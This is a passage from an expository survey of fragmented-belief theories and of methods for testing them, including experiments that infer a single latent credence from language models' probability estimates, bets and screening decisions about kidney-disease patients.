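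A theorist could instead add impossible worlds, including one in which the code is 107 but not prime, but the two rules would then have almost nothing to apply to. There would also be impossible worlds in which it is the 5th of July but not July, so the date would no longer settle the month. Almost no question that people can express would be part of another, even in the cases that made the rules attractive.

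Hoek could also abandon the rules, but the first rule follows from his principle about action together with the Duck Principle, so he would have to give up one of these too. The second is easier to drop, because its proof relies on the extra assumption about larger decisions. Dropping it would restore the explanation of why Juliet stops dialling. But the account of how Mandy connects Detroit with Michigan uses the same rule, so that account would need replacing.

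Even without either rule, the theory treats two questions, or two answers, as equivalent if they divide the worlds in the same way. So if Chip believes that his code is a three-digit prime, he must also believe that it is one of 101, 103, 107 and so on through the full list. Like other coarse-grained theories, it also implies that anyone who believes "107 is prime or it isn't" believes "107 is prime".

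### Circumstances and algorithms

Kipper and colleagues also think Hoek links belief too closely to action. Juliet might normally remember Romeo's number but forget it when she panics or when loud music is playing. She might give it to someone who asks but be unable to dial it. In such cases, her behaviour can change while the question stays the same.

They compare a belief to a match's tendency to light when struck. The match has this tendency even though it won't light without oxygen, because the tendency concerns normal conditions. They suggest that a belief similarly involves a set of possible worlds and a set of normal circumstances in which the person acts on it. These circumstances can include the wording, the surroundings and the person's state of mind, as well as the question the person faces. Two beliefs may then be true in the same worlds but differ in the circumstances in which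 the person normally acts on them.

In their 2022 Amsterdam Colloquium paper, *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal criticise question-based theories more generally. Yalcin thinks people miss consequences of their beliefs because it is hard to distinguish many possibilities. He measures this difficulty in bits, by taking the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers to a question and rounding up. But a chess player can easily see where the pieces are, although the question "What is the position?" takes about 133 bits. "Is there a forced checkmate?" takes only one bit, yet the player may be unable to answer it in the time available. Similarly, someone may know a three-digit code, which takes 10 bits, without knowing whether it is prime, which takes one. In both cases the difficulty comes from the calculation, not the number of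 possibilities.

The paper therefore adds the procedures, or algorithms, people use to make decisions. An agent has a belief if, in all the circumstances associated with that belief, the agent's procedure avoids, in time, the options that the relevant information shows to be worse. Chip can have a procedure for quickly answering "yes" when someone reads out the list 101, 103, 107 and so on, but none for quickly answering "yes" to "Is your code a three-digit prime?" He then has one belief without the other, although both are true in the same worlds.

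Procedures can also explain why people often form certain beliefs together. Most people check whether 294 is divisible by 6 partly by checking whether it is divisible by 2, so they usually end up believing both. Someone who has memorised a list of multiples of 6 may believe only that 294 is divisible by 6. An access table does not allow one belief without the other within a row, because the credences in each row respect every entailment.

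Hoek might object that a belief that depends on so many circumstances has little predictive value. Kipper and colleagues reply that we usefully predict that vases will break and sugar will dissolve, although these tendencies also depend on conditions. But we know independently that a match needs oxygen to light. To make a comparable prediction about Juliet, we would have to specify before she reaches the phone booth whether panic counts as normal. Kipper and colleagues offer their proposal tentatively and give no general way to decide this.

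### Recognising and recalling the same fact

Suppose an experimenter asks people whether a friend's number has a certain ending and, on another occasion, asks them to dial the number. An access table can have one row for recognition and another for recall, with any credence in each, so it can represent people who can recognise the ending but not recall it, recall it but not recognise it, do both, or do neither. But Elga and Rayo's theory doesn't predict which of these will occur.

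Hoek's theory connects the two tasks. By the first rule, people who can recall the ending should also confirm it when asked. By the second rule, people who confirm it and have any view about the last four digits should be able to recall it. The first prediction is plausible, at least for people who don't dial purely out of habit. The second is false of Juliet, and of most people who can't recall a name they would recognise. The access table describes these people better, unless Hoek can show that they have no view on the question they are trying to answer.

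The theories also differ when the question stays fixed. If the experimenter asks people to dial the number in a quiet room and then with loud music playing, the options and utilities can be the same both times. Hoek's theory then predicts the same choices as long as people's beliefs have not changed. An access table can have a separate row for the noisy room, so it allows people to succeed in one room and fail in the other.

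An access table can give an equally risky prediction only if the experimenter fixes its rows before seeing the results. A table with one row for recognising endings and one for recalling them would predict that someone who can recognise the ending of Romeo's number but not recall it will show the same gap with other numbers learned in the same way. Similarly, an experimenter could test language models that fail to recall facts in reverse by using one set of facts to predict which direction will fail for another.

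## When an attribution of fragmented belief can be proved wrong

An access table can be proved wrong if the observer fixes its rows in advance, but not if the observer adds a new row after every surprising answer. Several philosophers think defenders of fragmentation have not ruled out adding rows in this way.

### Rows as narrow as one likes

Norby considers a law that a defender of fragmented belief might offer: if you believe that *p*, you will act as if *p* were true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. The law is informative only if an observer can tell when a fragment is active. The only account Norby finds is that a fragment is active when its beliefs are guiding what the person does. The law then means only that people are disposed to act as if *p* when they are disposed to act as if *p*. A defender could replace "active" with conditions that psychologists have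 discovered, such as how recently someone retrieved a memory. But then those conditions predict what the person will do, and Norby sees no further use for fragments.

A weaker law would be that a belief guides a person in at least some circumstances. Norby objects that this is also true of states that are not beliefs. Suppose someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat. You know that the tooth isn't gold, but you talk as if it were, to keep the conversation going. You are then acting like someone who believes the tooth is gold, although you don't believe it.

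Hoek makes a closely related complaint about Mary and her beans, that we cannot predict her meals from her belief if the conditions are specified separately. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, call the kind of fragmentation that Elga, Egan and Rayo defend "just a restatement, and not an explanation, of the data", though they attribute this partly to a difference in aims.

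Norby's argument seems too strong where several beliefs become available and unavailable together. If a person on the train can use one fact from such a group, an observer can expect them to use the others, so grouping the facts helps with prediction. The argument is stronger if each belief becomes available under its own conditions. Norby points out that a picture of an octopus may bring to mind facts about octopuses but not facts about spiders, although the same memory system stores both. If every such difference marked a boundary between fragments, there would be almost as many fragments as beliefs.

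### Balancing fit against system

Elga and Rayo's answer is to balance fitting a person's behaviour against describing it systematically. In an example from *Fragmentation and Information Access*, Jack can give his neighbour's apartment number when he hears her name, Beatrice Ogden, but can't produce her name when he hears "23-H". A table with one row for each direction also predicts how he will do at tasks he has not yet attempted. He should be able to deliver a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden, but not to greet her by name through the door of 23-H. A table with separate rows for questions, letters and greetings could fit everything he has done equally well, but it would not predict how he will do at the next task.

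Elga and Rayo do not say how much better the fit must be to justify an extra row, so two observers could accept their answer and draw up different tables. They also leave open whether one table is objectively correct or whether tables are just models that theorists judge by their usefulness. On the second view, an observer can show that a table predicts worse than its rivals, but not that it misdescribes the person's mind.

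The rows need not match parts of the mind, so two aliens of different species can have the same information even if their brains work very differently. This is convenient for anyone studying a language model, but it leaves behaviour as the only way to check where the rows begin and end.

### Fragments as structures in memory

Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, look for a second check in psychology. They treat fragments as real, separate structures in memory. On their theory, people usually update one fragment at a time and may keep copies of the same belief in several. The mind removes contradictions within a fragment but not automatically between fragments.

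They also propose that people open a new fragment when they enter a new environment. Someone who learns the word "pusillanimous" in a café should therefore recall its meaning more quickly after a reminder of the café. This gives Norby a condition for activation that an experimenter can specify before seeing how the person behaves.

As evidence, Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite an experiment by Hupbach and colleagues. Participants learned a list of twenty everyday objects shown in a distinctive setting, such as a blue basket. Later they learned a second list from objects laid out on a table. Before the second list, one group returned to the original room and described what they remembered of the first session. The other group had no reminder and worked in a different room with a different experimenter. When later recalling the first list, the reminded group wrongly included many objects from the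 second, but they did not make the opposite mistake. The other group made fewer mistakes, about equally in both directions. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the reminder reopened the fragment containing the first list, so the new objects went into it. They argue that if memories were kept in a single undivided store, there would be no reason for the mistakes to run in one direction.

Unlike a list of behaviour, their theory explains the direction of the mistakes, but they proposed it after the result was known. They describe their principles as speculative, and the principles are somewhat flexible. If no fragment has a suitable heading, the search moves to one headed by some other noticeable feature, then to a recently active one, and finally to the largest. A theorist who could choose among these after seeing what someone recalled would have nearly as much freedom as one who could add rows.

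The theory also doesn't settle whether people have divided stores or limited access to one store. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between having two databases but reading only one at a time and having one database that is only half readable. They say they have "absolutely no idea" how to tell whether someone fails to find information because it is badly organised or because the search is poor. *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* presents this as a dilemma. If beliefs are dispositions, fragmentation restates what it is meant to explain, and if they are stored representations, the explanation comes from access instead. For predicting choices, which of these is right matters less than whether the boundaries between fragments are drawn using something other than the choices themselves.

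For language models, the training text might provide such boundaries. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, found that models can learn separate internal representations of one concept when it appears in different forms, such as English and Swahili. Early in training, small models learning several languages kept these representations almost entirely separate. An experimenter could therefore predict that a fact a small model learned in English will guide its choices in English but not in Swahili. The prediction would fail if the fact guided choices in both languages.

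### Four bets on one patient

A simple count shows how much an extra fragment weakens a prediction. Suppose someone offers an agent four bets that a patient has kidney disease. All four lose one point if the patient is healthy. If the patient is ill, they win 19, 9, 4 and 2 points respectively. If points measure utility, the agent should accept these bets when its credence that the patient is ill is above 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3% respectively.

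The agent can accept or refuse each bet, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. Leaving ties aside, only five are consistent with a single credence: the agent accepts no bets, only the most generous, the two most generous, the three most generous or all four. For example, an agent that accepts the bet that wins 4 points must also accept those that win 9 and 19. The other eleven patterns would count against the theory.

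Now suppose the agent has two fragments, each governing two of the bets. Within each pair, it can refuse both, accept only the more generous one or accept both. The two fragments can have different credences, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 possible patterns. If each bet has its own fragment, all 16 patterns are possible. Nothing the agent does could then count against the theory, and an observer couldn't use three of its answers to predict the fourth, so the theory would only list the agent's behaviour.

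The figure of nine assumes that the observer chose the pairs beforehand. An observer who pairs the bets after seeing the answers can fit 14 of the 16 patterns. The only exceptions are accepting just the least generous bet and refusing just the most generous one. If the fragments can also be unequal in size, two are enough to fit any pattern, however many bets there are. The observer assigns every accepted bet to a fragment with a high credence and every refused bet to one with a low credence. Even a theory with only two fragments therefore rules out nothing until someone specifies which choices belong to which fragment.

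More bets make the theories easier to test, as long as the number of fragments stays the same:

| Theory | Patterns allowed with 4 bets | Patterns allowed with 10 bets |
|---|---|---|
| One credence | 5 of 16 | 11 of 1,024 |
| Two equal fragments, chosen beforehand | 9 of 16 | 36 of 1,024 |
| One fragment for each bet | 16 of 16 | 1,024 of 1,024 |

An agent that decided each of four bets by tossing a fair coin would fit the theory of two equal fragments 56% of the time, so a match would be weak evidence for the theory. With ten bets, it would fit only about 3.5% of the time.

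The count also suggests a way to penalise extra fragments. Suppose that, under each theory, all the patterns it allows are equally likely. With four bets, each allowed pattern has a probability of 1/5 under one credence and 1/9 under two fragments. Answers that fit both theories then favour one credence by a factor of (1/5)/(1/9) = 1.8. If this happened with ten patients, and the answers were independent across patients, the factor would be 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. The theory of two fragments can overcome this penalty only with cases that fit its four additional patterns and that chance doesn't explain well.

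A similar check is held-out prediction, which means predicting responses that were not used to choose the theory. An experimenter could use fifty patients to decide which choices share a fragment, and then test that division on fifty others. For each new patient, the experimenter would use some of the answers to estimate a credence for each fragment, and then predict the rest. A division that fits only accidents in the first fifty cases should not improve predictions for the second fifty. Smolin and Wilder also test on held-out choices, and allowing a second latent number did not detectably improve their predictions.

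### Other explanations of a clash

Even a boundary that passes these tests may be unrelated to divided belief. Two of a person's answers can conflict for several other reasons, and each requires a different change to the experiment.

Apparent fragmentation may instead be random variation. Experimenters can check by asking each question many times, in fresh conversations if the agent is a language model. If chance is the cause, the agent should still accept generous bets more often overall than less generous ones, whereas a fragment should make it depart from this order however many times the question is asked.

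In a study by Vul and Pashler, participants guessed quantities such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, then guessed again either immediately or three weeks later. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, especially after the longer delay. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, who cite the study, suggest that the guesses drew on different fragments with different errors. But averaging would also help if each guess were the same estimate plus an independent random error. If the typical random error were 10 percentage points, averaging two guesses would reduce it to 10/√2, or about 7. A person regularly guessing high in one room and low in another would be better evidence for fragments.

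An agent may also change its belief by reasoning between one answer and the next. Egan accepts that a single belief state can explain different behaviour at different times if the person has updated it in between, and so relies mainly on dispositions the person has at the same moment. An experimenter studying people can reverse the order of the questions. With a language model, the experimenter can copy the conversation after the model has reasoned about the patient and put one question to each copy. Smolin and Wilder made such copies and found that models' beliefs change meaningfully as they reason. If two answers clash when the model reasons separately for each, but agree when both follow the same reasoning, the clash can be explained without divided belief.

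The agent may also have misread the task. In another experiment that Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe, participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. According to one message, there had been oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, but the next message withdrew this. When participants answered questions later, 90% still referred to these materials, although over 90% could recall the correction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the participants believed both the original report and the correction. But in one question the experimenters asked for "the possible cause of the toxic fumes", and someone might answer "burning paint" because the reports had raised that possibility. The experimenters could check this by asking participants what caused the fumes, given everything they now knew.

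Different desires are harder to rule out. Elga and Rayo allow each row of an access table to have its own utilities as well as its own credences, so a person's values may be divided while their beliefs are not. Changing the stakes can expose simple desires. Someone who would give up three points to avoid gambling will start to bet when the prize is large enough, and should be just as reluctant to bet on a coin toss. But no set of choices rules out every possible desire, because a difference in value can offset a difference in credence.

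The agent may also have reported its belief insincerely. To test this, an experimenter can reward accuracy by deducting points according to the square of the error in a stated probability. If the agent's credence is *p* and it reports *x*, the expected squared error is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)²,

which is lowest when *x* = *p*. Reporting 0.6 at a credence of 0.15 adds 0.45², or about 0.2, to the expected error. If the penalty is 100 points times the squared error, the false report costs about 20 points. An agent that cares about points and had been shading its reports should then move them towards its real credence. The gold tooth calls for a similar test. Someone who is only going along with the description should refuse an even bet that the tooth is gold.

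Finally, the two answers may come from different believers. Two people who share an email account can contradict each other without either being inconsistent, and the same may be true of two instances of a language model. To rule this out, a tester can put both questions to the same person or, with a model, ask both in the same conversation.

To support a claim of fragmentation, an experimenter needs to show that the agent had the information before the test supplied it. Partial cues can help, as in Norby's example of someone who can't name the capital of Oregon until they see the letters "Sal". Someone who had never heard of Salem would be unlikely to complete the word. Lucille's "Yes, of course" to the name Gretl is weaker evidence, because the question contained the answer. An experimenter should also ask her whether the youngest von Trapp child was Marta, and then whether it was Liesl,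 to check that she wouldn't agree to any name.

Response times can also help test an attribution. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum expect people to retrieve a stored belief faster than they can infer a new one, other things being equal. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should therefore take less time to confirm that there are eight than to confirm that there are fewer than 127.

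### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter predicts that a language model will use a patient's medical history when recommending screening for kidney disease, but not when betting on whether the patient has the disease. The model reads the history and answers eight questions, each in a hundred new conversations. In four of the questions, the experimenter offers the bets described above. In the other four, the experimenter tells the model to recommend screening if the chance of disease is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%, which match the thresholds of the four bets.

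The model nearly always recommends screening at all four thresholds, but it accepts only the bets that win 19 and 9 points. Taken at face value, its recommendations imply a credence of at least one third, and its bets imply a credence between 10% and 20%. Eight yes-or-no questions have 2⁸ = 256 possible answer patterns. A single credence allows 5 of these, and the experimenter's two fragments, each with its own credence, allow 5 × 5 = 25. The model's pattern fits the two fragments but not a single credence, and it is too regular to be due to chance.

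The model might have a credence of 0.6 when it considers screening and 0.15 when it considers the bets. But it might have a credence of 0.6 throughout and dislike betting. At that credence, the bet that wins 4 points has an expected value of 2 points, and the one that wins 9 has an expected value of 5. The model's choices would make sense if it were willing to give up between 2 and 5 points to avoid a bet. Or it might have a credence of 0.15 throughout and recommend screening out of caution, whatever the threshold.

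To separate these explanations, the experimenter removes the medical history and supplies the probability. The prompt now describes a patient picked at random from a ward where either 60 or 15 of the 100 patients have the disease.

| Explanation | Bets accepted if 60 in 100 are ill | Screening recommended if 15 in 100 are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Divided belief about the original patient | All four | At 5% and 10% |
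| Credence of 0.6 and a dislike of betting | Those that win 19 and 9 | At 5% and 10% |
| Credence of 0.15 and caution about screening | All four | At all four thresholds |

A model that misunderstood the bets could behave as if it disliked them, and a model that ignored the stated thresholds could look cautious. The experimenter can check for these mistakes by asking the model what it would win or lose in each case, and what it should do under the instruction if the probability is 15%.

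Even if the results match the first row of the table, the model might dislike betting on someone whose medical history it has read. To test this, the experimenter can restore the history and add a specialist's judgement that the chance of disease is 60%. The model should now accept all four bets if it had only failed to use the history, but should still refuse some of the bets if it dislikes betting on such patients.

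These choices would still not distinguish between some explanations. A model might dislike betting except when a prompt states a probability. It would then make the same choices as a model with divided beliefs, although an observer would need some reason to suspect such an odd desire.

The result is also hard to interpret if the model accepts all four bets after the experimenter asks it to list the patient's risk factors. Making the list may have given it access to a judgement that it could already use for screening, or may have led it to work out the probability for the first time in that conversation. With people, an experimenter could test whether the change lasts. Bendaña and Mandelbaum predict that the mind will merge two conflicting fragments into a consistent one when both are active together. A language model cannot show such a lasting change if it starts a new conversation with the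 same weights and no record of the last one.

Putting both tasks in one conversation may also give an ambiguous result. If the model's recommendation and bets now agree, its beliefs may be fragmented, and the earlier recommendation may have reminded it of what it knew. Or each instance may have had a single credence all along, and the answers clashed before because they came from different instances. If the answers still clash within one conversation, a difference between instances can't explain it.

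## Testing one inferred belief against many choices of a language model

Smolin and Wilder gave nine language models sixteen prompts about each of 500 patients and tested whether a single number per patient was enough to predict the answers. If it is, an observer can treat that number as the model's degree of belief that the patient has chronic kidney disease. They ran the same test on the hidden roles in a party game and the results of social-science experiments.

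### From answers to a latent belief

Their method resembles a standard way of scoring exams, the two-parameter logistic model. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on measuring what language models can do, describes how this model separates the ability of the person taking the test from two properties of each question: its difficulty, and how sharply it distinguishes stronger candidates from weaker ones. In Smolin and Wilder's version, each patient replaces a candidate, and the hidden quantity is the language model's latent belief about that patient, *z*, which lies between 0 and 1. Each yes-or-no prompt has a threshold *t*, which works like a question's difficulty, and a slope *b*, which is always positive. The odds that the model answers yes are

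[odds of *z* ÷ odds of *t*]^*b*,

where the odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). When *z* equals the threshold, the model is equally likely to say yes or no. Above the threshold, yes is more likely, and a steeper slope makes the model's choices more reliable.

When a prompt asks for a probability instead, the model's stated probability varies at random around *z*, and a further parameter controls how widely. This ties the latent belief to the scale of ordinary probabilities.

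The method also assumes that the answers are independent once *z* is fixed. In an exam, this assumption fails if two questions are about the same poem and some candidates already know it. Here, it would fail if something about a patient affected several of the model's answers without affecting *z*.

For example, suppose an observer takes the slope to be 2, uses the thresholds the prompts imply, and considers the latent belief about a patient, *z*, equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. A bet that wins two points or loses one has a threshold of one third. The model accepts it 5% of the time if *z* is 0.1 and 64% of the time if *z* is 0.4, so the observer first predicts a 34% chance of acceptance. The observer then learns that the model recommended screening when told to do so at a probability of 20% or more. The model would do this 16% of the time if *z* is 0.1 and 88% of the time if *z* is 0.4.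 This raises the probability that *z* is 0.4 to 84%, and the predicted chance of accepting the bet to 55%.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the thresholds, slopes and other parameters separately for each language model in each domain. They used about 64% of the cases for fitting, 16% for deciding when to stop fitting and 20% for testing.

### Why the link has to be restricted

Without the rule that yes becomes more likely as *z* rises, one number per patient could fit any set of yes-or-no answers. An observer could write a model's answers about a patient as a string of ones and zeros, put a decimal point in front and call the result *z*. Each prompt would correspond to one digit of *z*, and that digit would give the model's answer.

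Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, does the same with a smooth formula,

*f*(*x*) = sin²(2^(*xτ*) arcsin √*α*),

in which *τ* sets the precision and *α* is the only number to choose. With a suitable *α*, the formula can draw an elephant or reproduce a recording of a voice saying "Hello world". But *α* merely stores the data. To encode a thousand values at modest precision, it needs about 2,400 decimal digits, and it does not help anyone predict the next value.

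Testing on held-out answers exposes this kind of storage but does not rule out every strange link between stated probabilities and bets. Suppose a model accepts a bet on illness when it states a probability between 10% and 20%, refuses between 20% and 50%, and accepts again above 50%. Its stated probabilities would predict its bets perfectly, yet it would turn down a bet because the patient seemed more likely to be ill, which makes no sense for an agent that wants to win. Requiring a positive slope excludes this model.

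The restrictions have a basis in decision theory. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) consider agents that roughly maximise expected utility but choose with some randomness. They prove that once an observer knows such an agent's belief, its action gives no further information about the true state, and that as the agent becomes more confident of a state, its choices shift towards actions that are worth more in that state. These results have content only if utilities can't depend on the description the agent has read. Otherwise an observer could assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does after each description and 0 to everything else, and any behaviour would look rational without any belief about the unknown state.

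### Three domains and sixteen prompts

The patient profiles come from a United States health survey. Each lists twelve facts, including age, smoking, blood pressure and daily sodium intake. In the game, Werewolf, most players try to identify and vote out the werewolves, who secretly eliminate the others. A language model reads the transcript from one player's point of view and assesses whether a named player is a werewolf. In the scientific domain, the model reads what participants saw under two conditions of a survey experiment and assesses whether the average response was higher under the first. In one case, participants read about either a rising stock market or a ranking of mobile networks, then rated how blue-collar workers had fared over the past year.

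Each domain has 500 cases. For every case, one prompt asks for a numerical probability and two ask the model to choose among five levels of likelihood. The other thirteen prompts ask for a decision. One of these is a plain choice with no stated stakes, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve consist of four decision problems, each in three framings:

| Ratio *r* | Instructed probability threshold | Bet | Cost of missing a case, relative to a false alarm |
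|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | win 2, lose 1 | 2 times |
| 4 | 20% | win 4, lose 1 | 4 times |
| 9 | 10% | win 9, lose 1 | 9 times |
| 19 | 5% | win 19, lose 1 | 19 times |

An agent that cares only about the stated payoffs should make the same choice under every framing in a row. For the bet, the calculation in the kidney example gives the threshold of 1/(*r* + 1). For the costs, let *p* be the credence that the patient is ill. The expected cost is *rp* for failing to screen and 1 − *p* for screening. Screening therefore has the lower expected cost when *rp* > 1 − *p*, which again means *p* > 1/(*r* + 1).

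The model's vote and the matching bet can differ when its credence is exactly at the threshold. In one Werewolf case, the model plays Alex, who is not a werewolf. Six other players are alive, two of them are werewolves, and only one player has spoken. Alex has no evidence about Jamie, so a sensible credence that Jamie is a werewolf is 2/6, or one third. If told to vote against Jamie when the probability is at least 33.3%, the model should do so, but the matching bet has an expected value of zero, so it could reasonably decline. An observer who compared only these two answers would wrongly suspect that they conflict.

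The nine models range from Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, to GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI. The others are two larger Gemma 3 models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Smolin and Wilder rank them by their scores on a general capability index. Terra ranks highest, but a stronger model of the same generation was not tested. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship and Terra as the "balanced" model. If coherence continues to improve with capability, the results may understate how coherent the best models are.

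### Predicting decisions from probabilities, and probabilities from decisions

In the main test, the observer infers *z* for a new case from the model's three probability assessments and uses it to predict the thirteen decisions. The observer then infers *z* from the decisions and uses it to predict the assessments.

Smolin and Wilder score the predictions with the concordance index and *R*². The concordance index measures how often the predictions correctly order two cases in which the model gave different answers to the same prompt. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. *R*² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions explain, compared with always predicting the average answer to that prompt.

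For highly capable models, the results section reports concordance of 0.8 to 0.95 and an *R*² of 60% to 90%. Less capable models score much lower, and performance broadly follows the capability ranking. The introduction reports accuracy above 0.90 across the sixteen prompts, measured by AUC, which is the concordance index for yes-or-no answers. The two reports are hard to reconcile if both describe the main test, because the concordance range starts at 0.8. That range is safer to cite because it covers the numerical and five-level answers as well as the decisions.

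Sampling limits how high *R*² can go, so an *R*² of 60% is better than it may sound. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of saying yes about half the patients and a 10% chance of saying yes about the rest. An observer who knew these chances exactly would have a concordance of 0.90 but an *R*² of only 64%. The remaining variation comes from randomness in how the model selects its words, so no account of its beliefs could predict it.

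Predictability alone would be weak evidence of belief. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave models choices such as one between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients keep to the treatment. They fitted a simple formula that weights the differences between these ratings, and it matched 80.4% of the models' choices in new problems. The formula works directly from the ratings in the prompt, so an observer can use it without attributing a belief about anything unknown. (The rating that a model named as most important was the most influential one in the formula only 61% of the time.)

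Smolin and Wilder's observer never sees the patient's profile. It predicts a model's bets from the model's stated probability of disease, and predicts the stated probability from the bets. This is closer to what a belief-action principle requires, because one state has to account for behaviour in different tasks. A model that was consistently wrong about kidney disease could still score well.

### New framings and new domains

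In the main test, the observer had already seen how the model responded to each prompt in other cases. Smolin and Wilder also tested predictions for kinds of prompt and case that the observer had never seen.

To make such predictions possible, they replaced the separate thresholds with one rule for all twelve matched prompts. The rule starts from the threshold the prompt states or implies and adjusts it with one overall shift and one slope, both shared across all three framings. They fitted the rule on two framings and predicted choices in the third, so an observer might have to predict a model's bets without having seen it accept or decline one. They also fitted it on two domains and predicted choices in the third, then combined the two tests. For the most capable models, the ranking scores stayed close to 1 and *R*² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. For less capable models, the predictions were significantly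 worse than in the main test.

These ranking scores are higher than the main results, but the transfer tests cover only yes-or-no choices with explicit stakes and leave out the probability assessments.

*R*² is the more demanding of the two measures in this test. A model might assess patients equally well in every framing but need far better odds before it will bet. An observer who has seen only its screening decisions can still rank its bets correctly, because the model is still more willing to bet on patients it considers more likely to be ill. But the observer will predict that the model accepts many bets it actually declines, which lowers *R*².

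Results were similar when the observer inferred *z* only from the probability assessments, except that *R*² was lower when the observer predicted Werewolf choices from the other two domains.

### How much one stated probability captures

Researchers often treat a model's stated probability as its belief. To test this, Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based on the stated probability alone with predictions based on all the model's other answers. They divided the stated probability's concordance above chance (0.5) by that of the other answers. For example, if the stated probability gave a concordance of 0.87 and the other answers gave 0.90, the stated probability would capture 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, of the other answers' predictive performance.

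For the best models, the share was over 90%, so an observer can learn most of what such a model will do about a patient by asking it once how likely the disease is. For weak models, the stated probability was a significantly worse summary. When the comparison used *R*², the gap for several weaker models was largest in scientific forecasting.

A model's stated probabilities can help predict its choices even if they differ from its real credences. If a model always reported half its real credence, an observer who had seen enough examples could correct for this and predict its choices just as well. Checking whether the stated probabilities match the model's credences therefore requires comparing the fitted thresholds with the instructed ones.

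### The kidney bet again

Smolin and Wilder make this comparison for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. If a model follows instructions and reports its belief accurately, its fitted threshold should be 33.3% in all three framings when *r* is 2, 20% when *r* is 4, and so on.

Terra comes closest, and the differences between framings largely disappear. In the weaker models, the fitted threshold depends systematically on the framing and is often higher for a bet than for an equivalent instruction. This could explain why the model that puts an event at 60% turns down a bet at two to one. Suppose its latent belief is 0.6, its slope is 2, and its fitted threshold is one third for the screening instruction but 0.75 for the bet. That single latent belief then predicts that it will recommend screening 90% of the time and accept the bet only 20% of the time, even though these choices look contradictory.

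Smolin and Wilder conclude that even the less capable models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities. A model may use the same underlying assessment for every task but express it on a different scale in each.

The same figures also fit a divided belief. If the threshold for the bet were really one third, a credence of 0.2 would produce the same 20% rate of acceptance. More generally, raising the threshold from one third to 0.75 multiplies its odds by six, from 0.5 to 3. One model might have a single credence for each patient and bet at a threshold of 0.75. Another might bet at the proper threshold of one third, but use a credence for betting whose odds are, for every patient, one sixth of those it uses for screening. The two models would behave identically. Because the method estimates a separate threshold for each prompt,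 it fits both equally well, which is the same problem as in the street performer example.

One reason to prefer the first description is that it uses one credence instead of two. Another is that a betting credence at a fixed distance from the other would be an odd fragment, since it would contain the same information about which patients are more likely to be ill. The choice hardly arises for Terra, because its thresholds roughly agree across framings, which leaves little difference for either a second credence or a dislike of betting to explain.

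### Adding a second number

Fragments would be more interesting if they used different information from each other. Suppose a model's screening decisions depend mainly on the patient's age, while its bets depend mainly on whether the patient smokes. One number per patient could not represent this pattern, because the model would bet differently on a smoker and a non-smoker with the same *z*, and if it accepted one bet on the smoker, it would probably accept the others too.

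Smolin and Wilder tested whether two latent numbers per case would predict a model's answers better than one. The first number remained tied to the stated probability, and the second could affect the answer to each of the other prompts by any amount, including none, and in either direction. They predicted each answer from the other fifteen, so a number that affected only bets could be estimated from three bets and used to predict another. For all nine models in all three domains, the predictions were nearly identical to those from a single number. Allowing a more flexible, never-decreasing curve between *z* and each answer also made almost no difference.

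This result is evidence against some kinds of fragmentation in both weak and strong models. If a weak model's answers were hard to predict because one stable body of information guided its bets and another guided its screening, a second number should have improved the predictions. It did not, so the unexplained variation probably comes from chance or from influences specific to individual prompts.

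The experiment cannot distinguish between those two sources, because each model answered each prompt only once per case. If a model would always refuse the nine-point bet on a particular patient, for a reason that affected none of its other answers, the refusal would look the same in the data as an unlucky sample. Repeating the prompt would separate the two, but adding a second latent number would not, because it improves predictions only if it affects at least two prompts. The comparison could also miss a fragment that affected only a few patients, since each domain had only about a hundred test cases.

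Smolin and Wilder also looked for information that influenced a model's decisions but not its inferred belief. Among patients with the same *z*, those the model recommends for screening should be no more likely to be ill than the rest. If they are more likely to be ill, the model used evidence for that decision that *z* does not reflect. On Smolin and Wilder's measure, this difference averaged less than 5% of the overall rate of the event in that domain for highly capable models. They could apply this check to only 336 of the 351 combinations of model, domain and decision prompt, because in the other 15 the model gave nearly the same answer to every test case.

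### The same cue in every prompt

Most examples of fragmented belief involve memory. In *Fragmentation and Information Access*, whether Jack can connect his neighbour's name with her apartment number depends on the cue, as does whether a puzzle solver can think of "dreamt".

Smolin and Wilder's prompts give a model little chance to fail in this way, because every prompt about a patient repeats all twelve facts and names chronic kidney disease. A comparable test for Jack would mention both Beatrice Ogden and apartment 23-H in every question, and he would probably pass it.

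The model does have to supply general medical knowledge, for example that kidney disease becomes more common with age. The strongest models apparently apply such knowledge whether they are giving a probability, recommending a test or assessing a bet, which is some evidence that their knowledge is not divided by task. But every prompt names the disease, which is a strong cue. A better test for cue-dependent information would include a choice in which kidney disease matters but the prompt does not mention it, such as whether the patient should take ibuprofen every day for a bad back. A model could bet sensibly on kidney disease and still fail to consider the kidneys when answering that question. An access table would then need a separate row for that question, which none of the sixteen prompts would have shown.

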